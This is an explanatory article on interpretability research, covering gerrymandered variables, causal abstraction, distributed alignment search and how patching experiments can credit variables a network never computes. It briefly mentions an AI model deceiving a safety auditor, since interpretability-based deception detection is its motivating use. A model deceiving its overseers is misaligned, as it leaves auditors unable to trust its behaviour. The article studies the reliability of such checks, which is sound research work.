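# Tests for natural variables in neural network interpretability

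## What is a gerrymandered variable, and why does it matter inside a neural network?

Neural network interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems, work internally. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers used in those steps come from training rather than from a programmer, and the intermediate results have no labels. Interpretability researchers try to label them by picking out a quantity inside the network and proposing that it stands for, say, the truth of a sentence or an intention to deceive.

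A natural variable is a quantity that the network itself computes and uses, whether or not people have a familiar word for it. A gerrymandered variable is one that somebody defined to fit the cases at hand and that does not correspond to a unit the network computes with. The name comes from electoral politics, where a party draws a district's borders around the voters it needs. Both kinds of variable can fit the same data, so a safety auditor who relies on a gerrymandered "deception" variable may have a long record of correct calls and still have no reason to expect the next one to be correct.

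### A network small enough to work by hand

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a tiny network as its running example. The network computes "A and B", so its output is true only when both inputs are true. In a version with simpler numbers, true is 1, false is 0, and the middle layer computes the sum A + B and the difference A − B. The output is true when the sum exceeds 1.5.

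| A | B | Sum | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | true |

The pair of numbers in the middle is an activation, the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input position. A large language model computes a new list of thousands of numbers at every layer for every piece of text. An activation can be treated as a point in a space, which here is a flat plane. A direction is a line through that space along which a variable's value can be read or changed. Neither number in the table equals A, but half their sum always does. Adding 1 to both numbers raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, so A has a direction in this plane.

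A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a label from a weighted sum of activations. Researchers fit the weights using activations with known labels; here, weights of ½ and ½ give a perfect probe for A. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The difference equals 1 exactly when A is true and B is false, so a probe could read that fact without error even though the output rule ignores the difference.

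To learn how a network uses an internal state, researchers intervene by setting that state to a chosen value and watching the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives the theory behind this method, which treats the network as a causal model with its wiring as the causal graph. The input represents outside conditions and determines every internal value, and an intervention overrides one of those values regardless of its usual causes. This doesn't assume that the network has learned to reason about causes. The common form of intervention is patching, which copies in the value from a run on another input. In the run where both inputs are true, the activation is (2, 0). Copying in the value of A from a run where A was false changes the activation to (1, −1) and the output to false, as "A and B" predicts.

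A and B are high-level variables, which are quantities in a human-readable account of the computation. An alignment map is a function that translates activations into such variables and back. Researchers score a map by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patching trials in which the output matches what the account predicts. The map for A and B in this network has an IIA of 100%.

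### Grue, and a lookup table

The classic example of a gerrymandered concept is "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined in 1955. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. If that date is in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the two claims predict different colors for emeralds dug up after the date. *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes the resulting puzzle, the "new riddle of induction", as the challenge of explaining and vindicating our habit of extending "green" rather than "grue" to new cases.

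Goodman argued that we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen, so for them green would be the concept with a date in its definition. A more popular objection to grue, which Warren's *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (2021) sets out, is that an emerald somebody observed would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue.

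A researcher can build a gerrymandered variable for a neural network in a few minutes. She records the activations from 200 prompts, 100 on which a model lied and 100 on which it was honest, and makes a table that lists each activation with a 1 if the model lied and a 0 if it was honest. As a "deception variable", the table labels all 200 activations correctly, but a similar table could match any of the 2²⁰⁰ ways to sort 200 distinct activations into two classes, including a sort by coin toss. The table has no entry for a 201st activation. The researcher can add a rule for unlisted activations, but nothing in the recorded data favours one rule over its opposite. The counterfactual reply to grue also applies here. An activation is in the table only because somebody saved it, and the network would have processed it the same way if nobody had.

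A flexible enough function can behave like a lookup table, which nobody would publish as a finding, and the researcher using it may not notice. Interventions have the same problem when the alignment map has no limits, because under mild assumptions researchers can then map any network onto any algorithm. Even a linear probe for deception may be grue-like, tracking deception in the prompts its makers used and something else everywhere else.

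### Woodward's criteria

Philosophers of causation met this problem before interpretability researchers did. James Woodward is the leading defender of interventionism, the view that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. That definition takes the variables as given, and it is generous. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, illustrates this with a pigeon named Sophie, trained to peck at red things, who pecks at a scarlet paint chip. A variable with the values red and not-red is a cause of the pecking. So is a variable that lists every shade. Woodward holds that some choices are nonetheless better than others for causal analysis, and proposes criteria for telling which:

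- The values of one variable should exclude one another. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, show what goes wrong otherwise. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Give one variable the two values "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits", and the model has no room for both or neither hitting; in that model the shattering no longer depends on Suzy's throw at all.
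- One should be able to set each variable whatever the values of the others. If there is only one train, "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" cannot both be true, so they fail as two separate variables. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, adds that the verdict changes if one allows that there might have been a second train.
- Setting a variable should have a definite effect. Total cholesterol is the standard failure, and Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, works through it. A medium total can come from medium amounts of both main types, LDL and HDL, or from a lot of LDL and little HDL. HDL protects against heart disease and LDL does the opposite, so "set total cholesterol to medium" has no single effect on the heart.
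- Changes in the cause should line up with changes in the effect, which Woodward calls proportionality. Red against not-red lines up with Sophie's pecking. The list of shades does not, because a change from taupe to cyan makes no difference to her.
- The relation should be stable, that is, it should survive changes in the background conditions.
- Other things equal, a few strong causal relations are better than many weak ones.

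Requiring a variable to have a definite effect rules out the lookup table, because "set deception to 1" does not specify which of a hundred activations to install, and they may lead to a hundred different outputs. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an explainer on the mathematics of this idea, defines a good high-level variable more generally as one whose effect is the same across all the ways of realising it at the lower level. Dong points out that whether a variable passes depends on the effect in question. Total cholesterol, for example, may be a good cause of something other than heart disease.

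The criteria can also disagree, even in the four-row network. A and B describe its middle layer, but so do their sum and difference, and each description translates into the other without loss. A and B do better on independence, because every combination of their values occurs for some input, while only four of the nine combinations of sum and difference ever occur. The sum and difference do better on economy, because the output depends on both A and B but, in the other description, only on the sum.

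The problem extends beyond this example. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends this result to the whole family of linear structural equation models. The lesson, as *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) summarises it, is that the data may leave the choice of variables open even for someone who can intervene.

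Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, raises a different objection. Suppose that Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. We could then define a variable with two values, "red target, or food, or a tickle, or stimulation" and "none of these". This variable matches the pecking and covers more of the ways pecking might come about than "red" does, so a requirement of complete coverage favours it, but no scientist would accept it as an explanation. A requirement of stability counts against it, since each added route needs its own background conditions (light for the red target, an intact nose for the food), but Franklin-Hall argues that other strange variables can satisfy all of these standards at once. One could require that variables pick out natural properties, but she treats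 that as a last resort because Woodward wanted an account free of metaphysics.

Whether a variable is gerrymandered may depend partly on which possibilities are being considered. McDonald applies this idea to another of Franklin-Hall's variables, whose only values are cyan and scarlet. The variable works near a factory that makes paint in only those two colours, but not elsewhere, because a chip could be beige. Woodward and others similarly ask that a model represent only serious possibilities, which would presumably exclude brain stimulation from most accounts of pigeons. But someone has to decide which possibilities are serious, and McDonald observes that if people decide, we can no longer give a fully realist account of which event caused which.

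### The case that the choice is subjective

Some writers accept that conclusion. Halpern and Hitchcock write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." A traffic engineer blames an accident on the road design, a sociologist on the pub nearby and a psychologist on the driver's breakup, and a suitable choice of variables will accommodate each explanation. Any rule for choosing variables, such as "use only straight lines" or "prefer few parts", is itself a choice, and people come to trust it by checking that it gives sensible answers where they already know the answer. On this view, using a rule still relies on human judgment, but makes that reliance harder to see.

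The argument is right that modellers have a choice of variables, but some choices are better than others. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves hold that once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of intervening on them. They also offer guidelines for criticising a choice that yields inaccurate, misleading or incomplete equations. Woodward similarly holds that goals matter, but that once the goal is causal explanation, the system under study determines which variables serve it. By these standards, the small network has at least two good descriptions, and neither is a lookup table. The same position seems sensible for interpretability. A researcher need not show that a variable is the only correct one, but does need to show that it is not an artefact of the cases used to find it.

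### Natural, familiar, useful

Much confusion comes from treating three properties of a variable as one: being natural to the network, being familiar to people, and being useful for control. The small network is enough to show that they differ.

The middle layer perfectly encodes "A is true and B is false" in the difference between A and B. The network doesn't use this variable, so it isn't natural, even though the concept is familiar to people.

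A direction can also control the output without measuring anything the network distinguishes in producing it. Suppose we push the activation along the line that adds three to the difference for every one it adds to the sum. A large enough push makes the output true from any starting point. Reading along the same line means taking the sum plus three times the difference, which gives 0, 4, −2 and 2 for the four rows of the table. The one true case scores 2, between false cases that score 0 and 4, so no cut-off separates it from the false cases.

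A variable can be natural even if its description sounds bizarre. If we lower the output threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, the same network computes "A or B". Later layers that received only this output would have no information about whether A, B or both were true. If A is "the text is in French" and B is "the text quotes a statute", the variable sounds like one of Goodman's invented predicates. But it is a single unit for that network if the later layers treat the two cases alike. Franklin-Hall notes that whether a variable counts as disjunctive depends on the language used to describe it. A network's categories need not match those of human language, so an odd description is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove gerrymandering. The test is whether the rest of the network responds in the same way to everything the variable groups together, including cases that nobody consulted when drawing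 its boundaries.

### Four proposed tests

Researchers have proposed four ways to tell natural variables from gerrymandered ones.

1. Keep interventions within the activation distribution, the range and frequency of internal states that real inputs produce, and give no credit for effects that appear only outside it.
2. Prefer variables that explain the network's behaviour with few active parts and a short description.
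3. Repeat the search from another seed (the random starting point of a training run) or on another model, and keep the variables that turn up again.
4. Find the variable in one set of contexts and check that it still works in others.

Any such test must reject false variables without rejecting real ones. The four-row network shows how a test can reject a real one. Suppose we patch the sum from the run with only B true into the run with both inputs true, and leave the difference unchanged. The activation becomes (1, 0), which none of the four possible inputs produces. A strict version of the first test would discard that trial, even though the output depends only on the sum.

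## Why is a successful intervention not enough?

Patching is a stronger test than probing, because the output changes only if later layers use what the researcher changed. But the researcher still has to decide what to patch, and a flexible enough search can find a "variable" that passes every patching test even though the network never computes it.

### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

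Causal abstraction is the theory that many interpretability researchers use to decide whether a network carries out a given algorithm. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models and asks whether interventions on them agree. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a translation τ from network states to the algorithm's variables, and a matching translation ω for interventions, such that for every permitted intervention i:

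τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i)

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that. This is much stricter than requiring only that the outputs match, because it also covers what would happen if an intermediate value were different.

In the simplest translation, each high-level variable has its own group of neurons, where a neuron is one of the numbers in an activation. This rarely works for trained networks, because training tends to spread a variable over many neurons and to mix several variables in each neuron. So researchers first apply an alignment map φ, which rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and then assign each variable its own coordinates. The map must be reversible so that they can turn edited coordinates back into an activation.

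Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds φ by training. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the source of the four-row network, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each high-level variable gets. Start with a random φ.
2. Pick a base input and a source input, run the network on both, and record the two activations.
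3. Apply φ to both activations. In the base run's coordinates, overwrite those that belong to the variable with the source run's values.
4. Apply φ in reverse, put the resulting activation into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm and note its output, y.
6. Adjust φ, but not the network, so that the network gives y a higher probability.

Step 6 lowers the loss L(φ) = −Σ log p(y | base input, patch), where the sum runs over all training trials. After training, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out trials. If the task has two possible answers, random guessing would score about 50%.

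The target y comes from the algorithm, and the procedure doesn't check how the network would have arrived at it. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means that at least one of the maps the search could have returned makes the patches produce the predicted outputs. This is weaker evidence about the network when the search had more maps to choose from.

### The matching-pairs circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a circuit small enough to check by hand to show what can go wrong. The circuit's task comes from research on animal cognition. A participant sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

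The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the first pair matches, B2 is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is 1 if B1 equals B2. A different circuit computes D1, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and D2, which is the final answer, computed from all four objects in a single step. The output is a copy of D2. The circuit never uses D1, and no part of it holds the result of comparing the second pair.

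| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 (the answer) | Do D1 and D2 agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 1 | 1 | yes |
| match | differ | 1 | 0 | no |
| differ | match | 0 | 0 | yes |
| differ | differ | 0 | 1 | no |

The last column is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches. So B2 exists in this circuit, but only as a relation between D1 and the answer. The map from (D1, D2) to (D1, whether D1 and D2 agree) is reversible, so it is a legitimate alignment map.

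Under this map, patching gives the output the algorithm predicts for every combination, so the IIA is 100%. If we start with a base run in which both pairs match and copy in B2 from a run in which the second pair differs, D1 stays at 1 and the agreement changes to "no". D2, which is the output, therefore has to become 0, as the algorithm predicts. Patching B1 works too, even though nothing in the circuit uses D1, because changing D1 while holding the agreement fixed forces D2 to change as well. The map therefore creates a connection from D1 to the output that the circuit doesn't have.

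Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count the circuit as an implementation of the algorithm. The recovered variables carry the right information, have the right effects, and can take a wrong value and so cause a wrong answer, which satisfies three common criteria for representation. But they grant that many people will feel the circuit does not implement the algorithm, and that someone who solved the task this way would not have compared the second pair at all. B2 is not a natural variable here because nothing in the circuit computes it.

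### Any algorithm in any network

The circuit might look like a special case. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it isn't. Take any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions. Then an alignment map exists under which every patch of the kind DAS uses gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
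2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it, with no ties.
4. The network has room for the algorithm: enough layers to follow the order of its steps, a neuron for each variable, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

The proof constructs the map explicitly. We number the ordinary runs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Different inputs produce different activations, so each activation identifies its run. We can therefore choose coordinates so that each one alone identifies the run. This is always possible because there are more real numbers than items in any list. Each coordinate then determines the value of every high-level variable, because the run number does.

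Next, we copy one coordinate from run 7 into run 4. The result is a mixed code, such as (7, 4, 4), that no ordinary run produces. The map does not yet assign an activation to this code, so we are free to choose one. We work out what the algorithm would output with this variable taken from run 7 and everything else from run 4, and we choose an activation that leads to that output. The third assumption guarantees that one exists. Since a small change to an activation changes the output only slightly, nearby activations also work, so there are enough for every mixed code. We repeat this for each mixed code, layer by layer, until the map is complete.

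Each patch succeeds because someone looked up the right answer in advance and wrote it into the map. The map works like the lookup table for deception, but it also passes causal tests. Sutter and colleagues themselves call it an extreme form of overfitting.

The first assumption holds for text, since one can list all finite strings, and for digital images. It fails in theory for networks that take any real number as input, although a computer can represent only finitely many numbers.

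Many networks can give two different inputs the same activation, because they replace negative numbers with zero. Sutter and colleagues prove that before training, a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, almost surely gives every input a different activation, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activation. However, the smallest distance fell from about 0.085 between inputs to about 0.0003 between activations in the third layer, so a map that tells these activations apart must respond to very small differences.

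The third assumption can fail in language models whose final step has too little capacity for every word to be a possible top choice, but this seems rare in practice. The fourth depends mostly on model size, and a large model easily has room for an algorithm with a few variables.

The fifth assumption, that the model solves the task on every input, is the strictest if taken literally, since no language model does so on a realistic task. The proof needs it because the map φ cannot affect a run without a patch, where applying φ and then reversing it changes nothing. But IIA in these experiments counts only patched runs, which φ can affect, so a network that cannot do the task at all might still get a high score.

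### High scores in networks that have learned nothing

Sutter and colleagues tested this by comparing three kinds of alignment map: the plain neurons, linear maps (rotations and reflections of the activation space, as in the original DAS), and non-linear maps built from a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers or widening them.

A small network with three layers of 16 neurons learned the matching-pairs task with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA for the obvious algorithm was high in the early layers and dropped in the third, which would suggest that the network compares the pairs early on and no longer keeps the comparisons in a usable form later. With the most powerful non-linear maps, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Before training, the same network had random weights and could not do the task, yet the best of five runs with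 the most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80%.

In a related experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to compute the same rule by different methods, so the correct algorithm for each was known. The rule was "pairs one and two both match, or pairs two and three both match". They trained one network to compute it as stated, and the other to check pair two first and then whether pair one or pair three matches. At the second layer, where the training had placed the variables of the chosen method, linear maps gave the correct algorithm a nearly perfect score in each network, against about 75% and 65% for the wrong one. Non-linear maps gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores in both networks, so the researchers could no longer tell which network used which method.

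They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. The models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Of the four model sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect in untrained models but imperfect in the two smallest models after full training.

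The most informative test followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. The model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every snapshot, including the one before training, so its score gives no information about when the model learned the task. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect scores only as training went on. The linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. As the model gets better at the task, the map needs to do less of the computation.

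These scores come from held-out sentences, so the maps had not simply memorised their training trials. But those sentences reused names from the training trials, and when the researchers tested with new names, no map worked for the untrained model.

The theorem also guarantees maps that a search may not find. One of the algorithms for the small network copies the first object into a variable and computes the rest in one step. According to the theorem, a perfect map exists for it too, but all three kinds of map stayed at about 50%. The non-linear map reached over 99% on its training trials when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1,280,000. So IIA with a non-linear map can still fail, and a failure is some evidence, though it may be evidence about the map's capacity, since the first object does seem to be recoverable from the activations.

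### Rocks that run programs

A similar problem arises in the philosophical debate about what it means for a physical object to run a program. An early answer was that the object's states should map onto the program's states in the same order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes computation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun might pass through three different physical states, while a program passes through the states p, q and p again. If we label the rock's first and third states "p" and its second "q", the rock counts as having run the program under this answer.

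David Chalmers answered that a program's state usually has several parts. To run the program, an object must have a separate part for each, and these parts must affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails this test because labelling its history does not settle what it would have done if one part had been different.

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's demand precise. The maps in the new theorem's proof satisfy it, because they give each variable its own coordinate and changing one coordinate has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues point out that this makes the theorem a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's.

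The proof would fail if the parts had to be groups of neurons. One could argue for that requirement because each of these coordinates depends on the whole activation and so isn't a separate part. But the requirement would also rule out variables that researchers have good reason to accept. In the original DAS experiments on a network trained on the matching-pairs task, the two comparisons could not be found in any groups of neurons, but a simple rotation revealed them. Some change of coordinates therefore has to be allowed, and researchers disagree about how much.

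### Good news about control?

Geiger and colleagues also offer a more favorable reading of the theorem, in which its proof provides a way to control the network. For any suitable algorithm, the proof describes changes to the activations that make the network behave as if, for example, someone had set "the first pair matches" to false. The changes are modular, so one can set one variable without changing the others. On Woodward's account of causation, this kind of control is the mark of a good explanation. Other theorems, which show that any agent that succeeds at a certain task must contain a model of its environment, usually count as discoveries. On this reading, a theorem showing that every successful network contains an algorithm should not be an embarrassment either.

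This reply works for someone who only wants control, but even they may find the method useless in practice. To build the map in the proof, they must already know the algorithm's answer for every possible mixture of runs. Geiger and colleagues accept that interventions too complicated for anyone to find or carry out may not make for a good explanation.

A safety auditor also needs to know whether the model is deceiving her now, and being able to make it behave deceptively does not tell her that. With the right map, one can make untrained Pythia models complete the sentences correctly, even though they contain no knowledge of who gave what to whom. The map supplies the skill they lack, so the intervention shows what the network and the map can do together. Geiger and colleagues themselves think that more is needed to predict behaviour in cases nobody has examined.

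### Restricting the search to linear maps

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which removes the freedom that the proof depends on. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable angles, far too few to store the answers to a million patches. The restriction also blocks the trick in the matching-pairs circuit. If we plot D1 against D2, the four rows of the table are the corners of a square, with "agree" at two opposite corners and "disagree" at the other two. No straight line separates them, so no direction in that plane carries B2. In the experiments with a known answer, linear maps were the ones that picked out the right algorithm.

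This requires assuming the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes each variable along a direction, or in a flat subspace spanned by several directions. There is good reason to expect this, because a layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can easily use any information that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truth, grammatical structure and the state of a board game, among other things.

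Some networks encode variables non-linearly, though. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the position in the sequence. A single line can then hold several variables at different scales, and no linear map can separate them. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions, but a linear map can still find the plane the circle lies in. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a truly non-linear encoding, but most searches had used linear tools, which would have missed one.

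Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. When the linear score dropped in the third layer of their small network, either the network still represented the comparisons in a non-linear form that the linear map missed, or it no longer represented them and the non-linear map computed them itself. IIA can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers are inclined to trust the linear map because its score followed the Pythia model's accuracy through training, but they say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also noticed that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task itself.

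### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigate this last problem in *Whose Effect Is It?* They compare each learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation from the source run at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. In published results, learned directions often score higher than whole-state patching, although one would expect the whole state to set an upper limit because it contains every direction. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In another well-known result, a single direction for sentiment scored 109.8% at a place where copying the whole state scores exactly 100%.

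The explanation takes only a little algebra. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w list how strongly the output responds to each number in the activation. To first order, meaning that we treat the output as responding in proportion to small changes, whole-state patching changes the output by w·Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves the activation by (d·Δ) along d and so changes the output by:

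e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the activation space into perpendicular directions, these effects sum to exactly w·Δ. So one effect can exceed the total only if the others together push the output in the opposite direction.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The input changes only the first, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output responds equally to both, so w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1, and so does patching along the first coordinate, which is where the variable is. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w, roughly (0.92, 0.38), moves the activation by (0.85, 0.35) and has an effect of about 1.21. This effect exceeds 1 because of the 0.35 in the second coordinate, which the input never changes. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21, which brings the total back to 1. A researcher who ranks directions by their effect would prefer the halfway direction,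 although it describes the variable's location less accurately. If w were (0, 1), patching the whole state would have no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction would have an effect of ½, which resembles the dormant pathways that other researchers have described.

Suppose all inputs share the same w, up to scale, and θ is the angle between w and the average change in the activation. Intervening on the best direction then has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of intervening on the whole activation. This factor is 1.21 at 45 degrees, as in the example. In the language models that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, the median angle just before the output was about 80 degrees, which makes the factor more than 3.

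Whether a search finds such a direction depends on its training objective. The DAS loss, −log p(y), keeps falling as the probability of y rises, even after the patch has moved the output further than the source input would. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the last state before the output in fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, patching some direction could have a larger effect than patching the whole state, and DAS with its usual loss found such a direction in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was between 1.6 and 3 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. They then trained again from the same initial directions and changed only the loss, to the squared distance from the effect of replacing the whole input. At the last state before the output, this target equals the effect of patching the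 whole state. The effects of the newly trained directions differed from the target by a median of 3%.

The pattern was similar deeper inside the network. In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. When the researchers set the target of the squared-error loss to each place's whole-state effect, most of the excess disappeared. A second hidden feature that cancels part of the whole-state effect could in principle also explain the excess. But on grammatical tasks where the two inputs differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching in all 84 cases.

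Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is poor at detecting when patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state. It counts whether the output flips and ignores how far it moves, so once whole-state patching succeeds on every trial, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports a learned effect should also report the following:

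1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger, and give its margin of error.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above one, put the excess down to the training objective and don't count it as extra evidence about the place.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place at all.

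They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. A language model uses attention to move information from one word to another, and a learned patch can make later layers attend to a word they would otherwise ignore. The whole check takes at most five runs of the network per test pair. The table shows some of their results for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reading a movie review that contains the words "sweet" and "cherished". An effect of 1 equals the effect of replacing the whole review.

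| Place | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | not defined |
| last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 has a larger learned effect than "sweet" at layer 8, but a smaller whole-state effect. Freezing attention removes 89% of the learned effect at "cherished", so nearly all of that effect depends on a change in what later layers attend to.

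The check can reveal an inflated effect, but passing it doesn't validate a variable. A direction that mixes the variable with something irrelevant may still pass, with a modest effect and a ratio below one. The check also applies only to experiments in which the patched run should give the source run's answer. In the matching-pairs task, the predicted answer often combines one comparison from each run, so copying the whole state gives the wrong answer. The check therefore can't rule out the false B2, which has an IIA of 100% in this kind of experiment.

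## Does keeping interventions within the activation distribution rule out false variables?

A patch can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and the network's behavior in that state may not show how it normally works. One proposed remedy is not to count effects that appear only outside the activation distribution. The best argument for this rule is that one type of false variable passes a patching test only because the patch creates such a state.

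### A direction with two useless halves

Patching along a direction moves the base activation along it by the difference between its values in the source and base runs. This changes the output as intended only if the two values differ and later layers respond to the movement. A natural variable meets both conditions, but in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how the sum of two directions can also meet them when each direction meets only one. Makelov and colleagues call a direction disconnected if it varies with the input but later layers do not respond to it. They call a direction dormant if moving along it would affect the output but its value is the same for every input in the data. Patching along either direction alone leaves the output unchanged. Patching along their sum also moves the activation along the dormant direction, because the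 disconnected direction supplies a difference between the two runs.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. It takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so its output equals x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

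| Patch along | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixture gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, although neither of the two directions in it carries information from input to output. The patch moves the activation along the dormant direction by an amount proportional to cos α × sin α, where α is the angle between the patched direction and the disconnected one. This movement is largest at 45 degrees, so a search that rewards large effects will favour an equal mixture of the two directions.

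The patched activation (3, 2, 1) has a 2 where real inputs always produce 0, so a rule that keeps interventions within the activation distribution would exclude it.

### The same mixture in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model completed the kind of sentence that Sutter and colleagues later gave to Pythia. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John hands some milk to someone, the next word should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, the parts that move information between words, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use the signal to pick the other name.

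The MLP of layer 8, a block that processes each word position separately, is between these two groups. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. The block expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768 by weighted sums, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions are disconnected, with no effect on anything later.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) nevertheless found a direction in this block that seemed to carry the order of the names. The table below shows how patching along this direction changes the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The patches came from the same sentences with the two names swapped, so a successful patch should reduce the difference. A reduction of 100% brings the difference to zero, and a larger one puts the wrong name ahead.

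| Patched part | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the part that the main reading heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

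The minus sign means that copying the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The learned direction inside that activation had a large opposite effect, most of which depended on a part of the direction that no later computation uses. The learned direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, kept nearly all of its effect when the researchers removed the unused part.

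The MLP direction was also close to the even mixture that the theory predicts, with a disconnected part of length about 0.65 and a remainder of about 0.75. Using more dimensions did not help. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace reduced the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% when the researchers separated its disconnected and connected parts and patched them independently.

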